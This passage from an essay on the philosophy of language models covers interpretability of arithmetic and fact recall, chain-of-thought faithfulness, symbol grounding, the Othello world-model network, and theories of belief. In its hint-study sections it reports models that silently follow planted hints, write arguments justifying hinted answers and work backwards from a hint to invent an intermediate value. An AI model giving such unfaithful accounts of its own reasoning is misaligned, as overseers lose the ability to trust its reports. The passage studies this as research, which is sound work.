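The answer also depends on the level of description. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a network has no single correct division into parts, just as biologists can study an animal as cells or as organs. A model might use a bag of heuristics at the level of neurons and follow a rule at a higher level. But the higher-level description is justified only if it predicts what the model does with new inputs and after interventions. The description of Llama 3 as following the ordinary rules of addition has not passed that test.

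### What is missing for a bare inferential transition

The variable network comes closest to having the sentence-like representations and built-in logical rule that a bare inferential transition needs. Its step from "c = b" and "b = a" to "c = a" resembles a rule of logic, and its separate directions for names and numbers behave like parts that an experimenter can exchange. Millière and Buckner leave open whether these parts are arranged as they are in a sentence, and whether the procedure is as robust as a built-in rule. Researchers could test the arrangement by checking whether the network represents "a = b" and "b = a" with the same parts in different roles, and the robustness by giving it chains of five or more steps.

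The most useful experiment on the syllogism circuit would compare how it handles valid arguments and similar invalid ones. Even a positive result would not show that the model meets Boghossian's taking condition.

### Limits of the methods

Lindsey and colleagues found the features by training a "replacement model", with 30 million features, to imitate part of Claude's network. They kept Claude's own attention patterns fixed and added correction terms for the remaining differences, so the replacement matches Claude exactly on a given prompt. This match is weak evidence that the features are right because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the corrections absorb whatever the features miss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that when such features completely replace the original activations, the most probable next token stays the same on only about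 half of prompts. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), the best of four designs traced about 62% of the influence on the output through its features. Changing Texas to California is better evidence because the researchers made that change in Claude itself and got the answer they predicted.

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from that quarter. The Dallas case therefore shows that Claude can combine two facts internally, but not how often it does so.

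Small networks may be poor guides to large ones because their training is so different. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found that a small network trained only on multiplication represents the carry explicitly if spaces separate the digits of the answer. The paper suggests that large general models have not learned a systematic carry because their training never required one. But some circuits appear at every scale. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the example of induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

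The evidence is thinnest for reasoning models. Hu and colleagues report that the layers most important for mathematics change little during post-training, so circuits found in older models may remain in newer ones. But according to *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (November 2026), no earlier study had established that a reasoning model uses a conventional algorithm.

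## Are the reasoning steps a model writes down the steps that produce its answer?

Researchers have traced few circuits in reasoning models, so the chain of thought is often the most detailed evidence of how such a model reached its answer. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the model uses what it writes. Someone working out 17 × 24 on paper might write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add the results to get 408. If somebody changed the 68 to 78 before she added, she would get 418. Millière and Buckner point out that each step of written human reasoning is a key part of the input to the next, and that this need not be true of a reasoning model. A model might have memorized that the answer is 408 and write the other lines only because worked solutions usually contain them. Those lines would be correct but weak evidence that the model had reasoned.

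### What makes a chain of thought faithful

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe this as a path from the prompt, P, through the chain of thought, C, to the answer, A. In faithful reasoning, whatever matters in the prompt reaches the answer through the text: P → C → A. But a model can still attend to the prompt while it writes its answer, so it can also take a shortcut, P → A. Jia and colleagues require three properties of a faithful chain of thought:

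- Sufficiency means that the text settles the answer. In symbols, H(A | C) is low, where H measures how uncertain the answer remains once we know the text. Researchers can test this by showing another model the text without the question and seeing how confidently it predicts the answer.
- Completeness means that the text includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer. In symbols, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, so once we know the text, the prompt tells us nothing more about the answer. One test adds something to the prompt and checks whether it changes the answer without appearing in the text. Another blocks the model's attention to the prompt while it answers.
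- Necessity means that the answer depends causally on the text. Researchers test this by cutting the text short, inserting a mistake or replacing the words with meaningless filler, and checking whether the answer changes.

A chain of thought can have one of these properties without the others. The working for 17 × 24 is sufficient, because anyone who reads it can give the answer, but it isn't necessary if the model had memorized 408. If changing 68 to 78 in the working makes the model answer 418, the working is necessary, but it is still incomplete if the model also relied on a remark in the prompt that the working leaves out.

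The tests sometimes give conflicting results. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. One model acknowledged the hint's influence in its text 89.4% of the time, and the other did so 54.3% of the time. A test of sufficiency ranked the models in the same order, but a test of necessity, which hid the text from the model as it answered, reversed the order.

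### Hints that models use but don't mention

Most of the evidence on whether a model's written reasoning is complete comes from hint studies. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example multiple-choice questions in which the right option was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead argued for the option they had chosen. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put suggested answers in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion in about 25% of the cases where it had affected the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39%.

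Later results vary much more, so low faithfulness is not a fixed feature of language models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with public weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on how the text is classified, with three methods giving results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

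The findings also depend on which text researchers examine. Many reasoning models write a long working text and then a shorter reply for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them the model mentioned the hint in the working text but not in the reply, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. The reply was a poor account of what had influenced the model, but the working text usually included the hint. The working text matters more for the question in this section because the model writes it while working toward an answer.

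A model that never mentions a hint may still be using the steps it writes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint studies wrongly treat incomplete text as unfaithful, since any short text must leave out much of what happens in a network. In some models, more than half of the texts labeled unfaithful passed other tests of faithfulness. Models mentioned hints more often when allowed more computation, up to 90% of the time in some settings. They also found that a hint the model didn't mention could still affect the answer through the written steps.

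Barez and colleagues describe a case that shows how this might happen. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The last step was to multiply a cosine by 5, so Claude worked backwards from the hint, wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and arrived at 4. The written 0.8 may well have helped produce the answer, but Claude had chosen it to fit the hint. Dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 was also a small piece of reasoning, but Claude didn't write it down.

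### Training on the wrong steps

If a model learns from written steps because of what they mean, replacing them with irrelevant steps should make it worse. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this with mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. They used a standard search method called A*, which repeatedly explores the square n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

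where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. A program recorded each step of the search, and another program could check whether a written search followed the rules.

The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model saw only the correct paths. A second saw the search for each maze before its path. A third also saw a search before each path, but the search belonged to a different maze. These are the percentages of new mazes that each model solved:

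| Training data | Similar mazes | Cave-like mazes | Correct paths in similar mazes that followed a valid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0 | 0.1 | – |
| Correct searches and paths | 79.9 | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| Swapped searches and paths | 83.3 | 11.7 | 0.0 |

The model trained on swapped searches usually found the right path after writing a search that didn't fit the maze it was given. Further training that rewarded correct paths raised its score on similar mazes to 99.5%, but its searches remained invalid. The model trained on correct searches had not fully learned A* either, since it did worse in caves, where A* works just as well. In a separate test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, a model trained on correct searches solved only 16.2%, and about half of its correct paths came after a valid search.

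*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* argues that imitating people's written steps counts as reasoning because it produces new information. The swapped search is a difficulty for this view because, as a person would read it, it contains no information about the maze. The mazes are new, so something in the model must still compute the path. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) suggests tentatively that the extra text acts like a helpful addition to the prompt, making a correct solution more likely without having to mean anything to a reader.

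Results from models with about 380 million parameters that can only solve mazes may not apply to chatbots. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they trained an existing 8-billion-parameter language model on the mazes, but the written searches were not in ordinary English either. The experiment shows that written steps can improve answers without making sense as steps, but not that a general model ignores the meaning of a sensible calculation. On familiar mazes, when the model trained on correct searches found a correct path, it had nearly always written a valid search first.

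### When further steps stop changing the answer

A chain of thought can also be necessary as a whole although much of it does nothing. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested three reasoning models on problems in mathematics, logic and science. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. If pᵢ is the model's confidence in its answer after i sentences, then sentence i changed it by

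Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

The "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest rise. In gpt-oss-20b, this rise was typically about 4.6 times the next largest, so the answer tended to appear suddenly. Depending on the type of problem, Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after 13–23% of its text and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The text after the boundary still included doubts and rechecks, but the answers stayed the same.

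Scalena and colleagues then altered some of the numbers that gpt-oss-20b had written while solving competition problems. The model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and made it answer there, and in 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary. Altering half the numbers reduced these figures to 27% and 72%. The model was evidently using much of what it had written before the boundary.

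The later text may matter more than the researchers suggest. Someone who checks a sum and finds no mistake keeps her answer, but the check still matters if she would have changed the answer after finding one. Altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, although the altered numbers may have misled the model rather than changed the result of a proper check. A better test would be to plant a mistake before the boundary and see whether the model's later rechecking corrects it. The study also left out problems that the models could answer correctly without writing anything, so it can't be used to estimate how often an entire chain of thought is unnecessary.

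In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the importance of a step by letting a model continue 50 times from each point in its text and counting how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, a remark that a point's coordinates might be wrong raised the chance of reaching that answer from about 52% to 94%, because it led the model to a wrong sign. A similar remark earlier in the text had no effect. In one small model, only 1.8% of steps changed the chance by more than ten percentage points. When the researchers asked another version of this model to judge whether the narrator of a story had behaved badly, 58% of its responses contained at least one such step, compared with only 15% when the prompt suggested an answer.

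However, a step can be necessary without changing the chance of reaching the answer. Before she writes anything, a person who always multiplies correctly is already almost certain to reach 408. No line makes that outcome more likely, but she may still need every line. Du and colleagues recognise this, and give the example of a model that reliably evaluates a logical expression part by part. But they go too far in saying that some problems are "effectively solved" before the response begins, because the 50 continuations include all the steps the model has yet to write. Scalena and colleagues avoid this problem by making the model answer immediately.

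### Tasks that need written steps

If a model cannot solve a problem in one pass, it can't have had the answer before it started writing. As the mathematical results on transformers suggest, this is true of many problems with a long series of dependent steps. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, make this the basis of a definition. They treat reasoning as a search through a series of states,

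s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁),

where x is the problem, and where both the next step and the decision to stop depend on the results so far. Since a single pass cannot continue until it finds a solution, they conclude that researchers should look for reasoning in the steps a model writes. This definition excludes short inferences that fit into one pass, such as Claude's step from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and few of the philosophical accounts of reasoning would draw the line there.

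Experiments give some support to the idea that models rely on written steps when they need them. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut a model's written reasoning short or added mistakes to it, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. The effect was largest on a set of algebra problems and a set of logic problems, which the paper suggests may be because the model could not do these tasks well without writing. Du and colleagues similarly found at least one important step in almost every response to difficult competition problems, and in fewer responses to easier ones.

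The text before the commitment boundary also looks like an attempt to find an answer. In many of gpt-oss-20b's solutions, the model became fairly confident of a wrong answer and then replaced it. These solutions were more than twice as long as the ones where it went straight to its final answer. When it solved the same problem again, it tended to consider the same wrong answers. This would be surprising if the model had already settled on an answer and was only imitating the style of a worked solution.

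A model may need to write something without needing the text to mean what it appears to mean. Every token gives it another pass through the network, and the maze models benefited from text that described the wrong maze. A worse answer after deleting the line isn't enough to show that a model uses a written 68 as the number 68. Changing the 68 to 78 and getting 418 would be much stronger evidence.

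### The text as working memory

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the text a model writes is its working state and need not be a report of its reasoning. The paper compares the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses her memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. She has to write down what she needs to continue, but not every calculation, and she may use abbreviations that mislead other readers.

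On each pass, a language model has only the text so far to work with. The activations carried forward from earlier passes add no further information, because the model could recompute them from that text.

Levy and colleagues illustrate the difference between a state and a report with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each one from the numbers before it, using

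Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀.

The program needs the first five numbers to get 42, but a reader can't tell from the list how it does so. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would mislead a reader but work just as well for the program.

So a chain of thought can be necessary for an answer and still explain it poorly. It is less clear how much of a real model's text works like the second program. Models learn to write from people, so the ordinary meaning of their words is a reasonable first guess at how the model uses them, and experiments can test that guess by changing a written number. The guess is plainly wrong for the swapped mazes, but the model need not have hidden a code in the text, because the extra passes might have been enough.

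A working state can also be part of reasoning. When a person multiplies on paper, she uses the 340 and the 68 to reason, not to describe her reasoning. If a model uses its text the same way, it matters little to Shea's or Buckner's account that the text leaves out how the model got from one line to the next, as long as it used a general procedure. The text alone cannot show whether it did.

### What an unfaithful chain of thought shows

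People also give reasons that didn't produce their conclusions, and nobody infers from this that they never reason. Kambhampati and colleagues, citing a 1977 paper by Nisbett and Wilson, note that people's explanations after the fact are meant to teach or convince a listener and may reveal little about how they reached a conclusion. But this comparison fits an explanation given after an answer, such as Claude's mistaken account of how it had added two numbers, better than a chain of thought. A chain of thought is more like a student's rough working. A student whose working had nothing to do with her correct answer might have remembered the answer, worked it out in her head or copied it from a neighbour.

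Models sometimes do something like copying. If a model gives whatever answer a hint suggests, even a wrong one, its answer doesn't come from reasoning about the problem. This is true even if the model writes a long argument for it, although the model may have reasoned about how to make the argument fit the answer.

In other cases, the steps that produce the answer seem to happen outside the text. Barez and colleagues describe models that write a wrong intermediate result and later use the right one without mentioning the correction. For example, a model might calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value, 13, to find the perimeter. The 13 must have come from somewhere other than the written calculation, perhaps another calculation or memory. The text doesn't show which, but experiments on the model's activations might.

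A model may also be able to recognise a bad step that it has written. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), researchers showed models their own solutions in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended reasoning mode, found a clearly illogical step in all 13 solutions where people had confirmed one. The researchers took such results to suggest that the strongest models are aware of their logical errors. However, Claude also reported illogical steps in 40 of the other 56 solutions, so its results may mainly reflect a tendency to call steps illogical. Finding an error afterwards also doesn't mean that the model noticed it while writing.

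If a model's chain of thought is unfaithful, we lose one piece of evidence that it reasoned, but it may still have done so. Boghossian requires a reasoner to take its premises to support its conclusion, and even a faithful chain of thought would not settle whether the model did. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would look for a logical rule operating among the model's internal states, and such a rule could operate even if the model described it incorrectly. Unfaithfulness matters least on Brandom's account, because a reason can justify a claim without having produced it. A model that copied 408 from a hint could still defend the answer with correct working, and withdraw it if someone found a mistake.

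## Can a model's internal states be about the world?

A belief can be true or false only if it is about something. The belief that Paris is in France is about Paris, and it is true because Paris is in France. If none of a language model's activations are about anything beyond the text, the model has no true or false beliefs about Paris and can't know anything about it, however reliably it writes that Paris is in France. A model trained only on text has never encountered the things the text describes, which is an obvious reason to doubt that its activations are about them.

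### Learning from words alone

If you look up a word in a dictionary of a language you don't speak, you find only more words you don't understand. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this example to introduce the symbol grounding problem. People can interpret the symbols in a computer, but Harnad asked how symbols could have a meaning that did not depend on people's interpretation. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), he answered that the senses must ground a basic set of words. Perception gives us copies of the things we see and picks out the features that sort them into categories. We can then learn other words from descriptions, as when someone who can recognise horses and stripes learns what a zebra is. A model trained only on text seems to lack this basic set of grounded words.

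Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the same point in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people on separate islands talk by telegraph, and a very intelligent octopus listens in on the cable. It has never seen a tree, but it learns how the two people use the word "tree" and can imitate either of them. Then one of the islanders invents a catapult and describes it to the other. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus could not connect the description to anything in the world, and that a language model is in the same position.

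Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a causal chain does run from cats to the model, because cats cause people to write about cats and that text shapes the model's activations. They add that representation doesn't always need a direct cause. A barometer represents a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading; a fall in air pressure causes both. They also argue that an intelligent octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. In one experiment, transformers trained on symbols from a process with hidden states came to encode in their activations how probable each hidden state was, given the symbols so far.

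That experiment is good evidence that a network can learn about a hidden source from its output, although the source was a simple artificial process. Another of their replies is weaker. They write that the octopus clearly carries information about the catapult, because it can predict what the two people will say about it. But Bender and Koller claim that these predictions would fail. The octopus's success would depend on how much it had already heard about levers, ropes and stones, and language models have read a great deal about all three.

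### What makes a state a representation

To decide whether a model's activations are about cats, we need to know what makes any state about anything. Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from existing theories and argue that language models meet each of them:

| Condition | What it requires | Evidence they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The state makes some fact about the world more probable | Probes that read facts from activations |
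| Causal power | The state affects what the system does | Interventions that change the output as predicted |
| Ordinary reasoning | The state affects behaviour in ways that make sense as reasoning | GPT-4 weighs an object's shape and purpose much as people do when judging whether it is a mop |
| Structure | Relations between states mirror relations between the things represented | Colour words that are arranged in a model roughly as people perceive colours |
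| Selection | Something like evolution shaped the state to carry its information | Training, which keeps the weights that reduce error |

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state R carries the information that p only if P(p | R) = 1, given certain background conditions. Others require only that the state raise the probability of p, so that P(p | R) > P(p). Smoke carries information about fire in this weaker sense, but it can't be mistaken about fire the way a belief can, so a theory of representation has to explain how error is possible.

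Millière and Buckner illustrate the difficulty with a frog. A state in the frog's brain occurs when a fly passes, and the frog snaps. Occasionally a bee causes the same state. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "fly or bee", and the frog made no mistake about the bee. Looking at how the frog uses the state doesn't help, because it snaps at both. The usual solution is to ask what the state is for. Frogs with this state survived because it helped them catch flies, so its function is to detect flies, and when a bee causes it, it misrepresents the bee as a fly.

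A history of selection does not always single out one function. Karen Neander argued that the state that makes a toad snap at prey represents small, dark, moving things. On this description, a toad that snaps at a bee makes no mistake. The same problem arises for language models, because a state that tracks a fact usually also tracks what people write about it.

Structure has a similar weakness. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested GPT-3, which had learned only from text. They showed it grids of 0s containing a single 1 and asked for the direction of the 1. After examples that covered only north and east, GPT-3 could also answer for south and west. It had evidently learned how the directions relate to one another. But it did equally well when the experimenters rotated the whole scheme, so the relations alone did not determine which way was north. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that many sets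 of things can share one structure, so structure must be combined with other conditions.

### The Othello network

The best-studied example is a network trained on Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 grid. Placing a disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it encloses, so a square can change colour many times in a game. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes training a transformer only on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or any information that there was a board. The network has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. According to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), the moves in the training games were chosen at random from the legal ones, so there was no strategy to learn.

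The network nearly always produced legal moves. There are far too many possible games to memorise, and when the researchers left every game that began with one of the four opening moves out of the training data, the network produced legal moves in those games just as reliably. They then trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

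The probes might have computed the board themselves from a record of the moves in the activations. To rule this out, the researchers changed the activations to encode a different colour for a chosen square. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to that board. The network was therefore using the encoded board, and its success depended on its activations corresponding to the actual board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

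Later work found that the network combines thousands of local rules, each covering a small part of the board, rather than applying a few simple principles. Some of these rules conflict. This resembles the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3's arithmetic. The finding counts against the network having a single, coherent model of the game, but not against it representing the board, since a rule that responds to the colours of certain squares needs information about those colours. There is no evidence that the network plays out future moves to find a good one, although researchers have found signs of looking ahead in a network trained on chess.

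A bigger limitation is that an Othello board is unusually easy to represent. The list of moves completely determines the position, and since a program generated the games, there was never a physical board. The experiment shows that training on text can produce states that represent something the text never mentions, but not that it can produce states about Paris, because no amount of text determines where Paris is.

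Researchers have looked for such states in general models. Probes can read the locations of cities and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2, which shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it as a map. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with those for California inside Claude, and its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is evidence that the model uses these features. They also found that the same features are active for a concept in English, French and Chinese, so these features do not just track a particular word. They might still track a pattern in how people write about Texas rather than Texas itself. To decide between these descriptions, we have to ask what the features are for.

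### What training selects for

According to Grindrod's *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière set two conditions in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) for a state to represent something. The state must have a causal and informational link to that thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. They think that text written by people supplies the link, just as historical texts link us to Aristotle. The function is harder to find, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, which on the face of it selects for states that track text rather than the world.

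Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that post-training can give a model's internal states the missing function of tracking the world. When people rate answers partly for factual accuracy, training favours the states that help the model get the facts right. A state that then leads the model to a false answer has failed to perform its function. On this view, a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world, because it improves a model's contact with things but does not determine the function of its states. Goldstein and Levinstein, by contrast, suggest that models that process images escape the problem.

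Goldstein and Levinstein also think that pretraining may be enough, because representing the world is a good way to predict text. Representing some physics, for example, helps a model predict the next word of a physics textbook. The frog example supports this view. We say that the frog's state has the function of detecting flies, even though evolution favoured detecting flies only because it helped frogs survive.

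Grindrod disagrees, and imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing. The model would predict new text well even though its states had nothing to represent. But the important difference from ordinary text is that nothing outside the artificial language explains its patterns. People write that Lyon is closer to Geneva than to Paris because it is, so representing French geography helps a model predict what they write.

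A better reason to doubt that pretraining is enough is that text is sometimes false. Many people have written, falsely, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting this sentence wherever writers tend to use it, whether or not it is true. Post-training for accuracy rewards the model for denying it, provided the people rating the answers know it is false. If they believe it too, post-training selects for tracking what the raters believe, which is the problem of the fly and the bee again. Rewards from automatic checks on mathematics or code avoid this problem, but only for subjects that a computer can check.

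Grindrod also finds it odd that a fairly marginal stage of training should make the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing, when GPT-3 was already impressive before it. This objection has lost some of its force since 2024, because developers now rely on post-training to make reasoning models. It also relies on impressiveness as a sign of function, whereas a state's function depends on why training kept it, not on how much it contributes to performance. Hu and colleagues report that post-training changes the layers most important for mathematics very little, which is a bigger problem for Coelho Mollo and Millière. They could answer that selection can preserve a useful state as well as create one, as evolution still preserves the frog's state. But they would need evidence that post-training would have removed or altered these states if the states had not tracked the facts.

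### Do a model's words mean anything?

Whether a model's sentences have meaning is a separate question from whether its internal states do. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of someone who speaks no French but reads French sentences aloud from a phonetic script. She has beliefs, but it is unclear whether she means anything by the sentences. Conversely, a photocopied page has meaning although the photocopier has no mental states.

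Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. In their main example, Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so they argue that her intention must have determined what "bat" meant. They extend this to all words, because any string of letters could mean anything, and a speaker has to intend to use the conventions of a particular language. They say we treat a chatbot's sentences as meaningful only by pretending that a competent speaker produced them.

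Their case against models having such intentions depends partly on a mistake about how models work. They write that a model encodes "bat" the same way whether the word refers to the animal or the club. That is true only of the embedding that enters the network. In later layers, the activations for "bat" in a sentence about caves can differ from those in a sentence about baseball. This does not show that the model intends anything, but it removes one reason to say it could not.

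Other philosophers are externalists, who hold that what a speaker's words refer to depends partly on facts outside her. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply this view to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*. Suppose Lucy reads on a website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano, but she has still said something false about Peano. The name refers to him because she got it from people who use it for him. A model also gets its words from people, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for its words to refer.

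Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a speaker who borrows a name must also intend to use it as others do. The philosopher Saul Kripke, who helped to found externalism, pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that this intention must be very slight, since most people could not describe it, and they see no clear argument that models lack it. Others have proposed that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because developers build the model to continue existing patterns of use. Even if the externalists are right, little follows about a model's internal states, because its word "Peano" could refer to Peano even if nothing in its activations represented him.

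Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), explain how a model could inherit meaning without having any intentions. If a page blows into a broken photocopier, the copy still means what the original meant. But if a program picking words at random produced "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence would mean nothing as a whole. Unlike that program, a language model produces intelligible sentences reliably, and it does so because its training text was intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if English words had different meanings but the same statistics, the model would produce the same output. This is true, but a photocopier would also produce the same page whatever its words meant, and they accept that photocopies have meaning.

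Inheritance does not explain names that a model makes up. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe the person's life. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him before. Lederman and Mahowald also imagine a model that draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts. The training text cannot contain names for those parts, because the picture did not exist when the text was written.

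Lederman and Mahowald find problems with each way that the people involved might give these names their meaning. Human feedback in post-training probably isn't the source, because models without that training also seem able to introduce names. The user need not be the source either, since a random program could produce the same request by accident and the name would still seem to refer. If readers could give any text its meaning, then marks the wind left in the sand would have meaning too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. If it does refer to someone, Lederman and Mahowald argue, the simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre, which it could do only if models have attitudes such as beliefs and intentions.

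## What would make it correct to say that a model believes something?

An internal state can represent something without being a belief. A woman can imagine that her keys are in her bag, and so represent them as being there, without believing it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes this point about language models, and adds that truth is the standard for belief, so a false belief is defective in a way that a false daydream is not. The paper also considers a quick argument that models must have beliefs, because they know that Paris is the capital of France and knowledge is a kind of belief. It treats this argument as too simple, and anyone who doubts that models have beliefs will also doubt that they know Paris is the capital.

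In March 2025 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The answer is cobalt, because manganese has atomic number 25 and cobalt has 27. *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* reports that Claude was sometimes right, sometimes wrong, and in one reply gave both iron and cobalt as the answer. Whether Claude believed that the answer was cobalt depends on what belief requires. It also depends on what "Claude" refers to, since the same weights produced every answer but in separate conversations.

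### Representationalism

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right causal role. Roughly, a belief guides action together with desires, combines with other beliefs in inference, and changes in response to evidence. For example, a woman who wants her keys and believes they are in her bag will reach into it. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes how researchers could look for such a state in a model. They would pick a candidate representation, compare what it does with what beliefs, desires and intentions typically do, and call it a belief only if it functions like a belief and not like a desire or an intention.

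In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) give the example of a user who mentions something about herself that the model uses later in the conversation. A representationalist would not count this as belief until researchers had found a representation with that content and shown that it contributed to the later answer.

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that models represent the world. Nearly every theory of belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they consider it an open question whether models have these. They argue that a text-only model's lack of a body does not rule out belief, because people also do much through text, and a person who could act only in text could still have beliefs. They find more striking evidence in coding agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. These agents divide a goal into parts,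 run tests and change their plans when a test fails. It is natural to explain this behavior by beliefs about the code and a desire to finish the job.

Goldstein and Levinstein also give three reasons for doubt. Users set the agents' goals, most agents start each session with no memory of the last, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies that a prompt can easily redirect. The first reason is fairly weak, since an employee has beliefs about how to reach a goal her manager chose. The third is more serious, because a state that guided action under one prompt but not another would hardly play the role of a belief.

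The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a believer must be able to change her mind when she meets strong evidence against her belief. This raises another doubt about whether models have beliefs, because their weights don't change after training. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model can still respond to evidence within a conversation. They suggest that its activations could be occurrent beliefs, meaning beliefs in use at a particular moment, even if the fixed representations in its weights are not beliefs.

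The main difficulty for representationalism is to say which causal role makes a state a belief. Llama 3 does arithmetic with many separate heuristics. A model might similarly have one state that affects its answers about the periodic table and another that affects its calculations with atomic numbers. If the two states conflicted, it would be unclear which was the belief.

### Interpretationism

Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system's beliefs are those included in the best rational explanation of its behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a version that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply to chatbots. On this version, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. The system's internal states matter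 only through their effects on what it does.

On this view, we can attribute beliefs to something only if we also attribute desires to it. A woman reaching into her bag is evidence that she believes her keys are in it, but only if she wants her keys. Beckmann and Butlin report that Goldstein and Lederman attribute to chatbots a desire to be helpful, honest and harmless, along with any goals the prompt sets. If a chatbot wants to be honest and says that the element is cobalt, the natural explanation is that it believes this.

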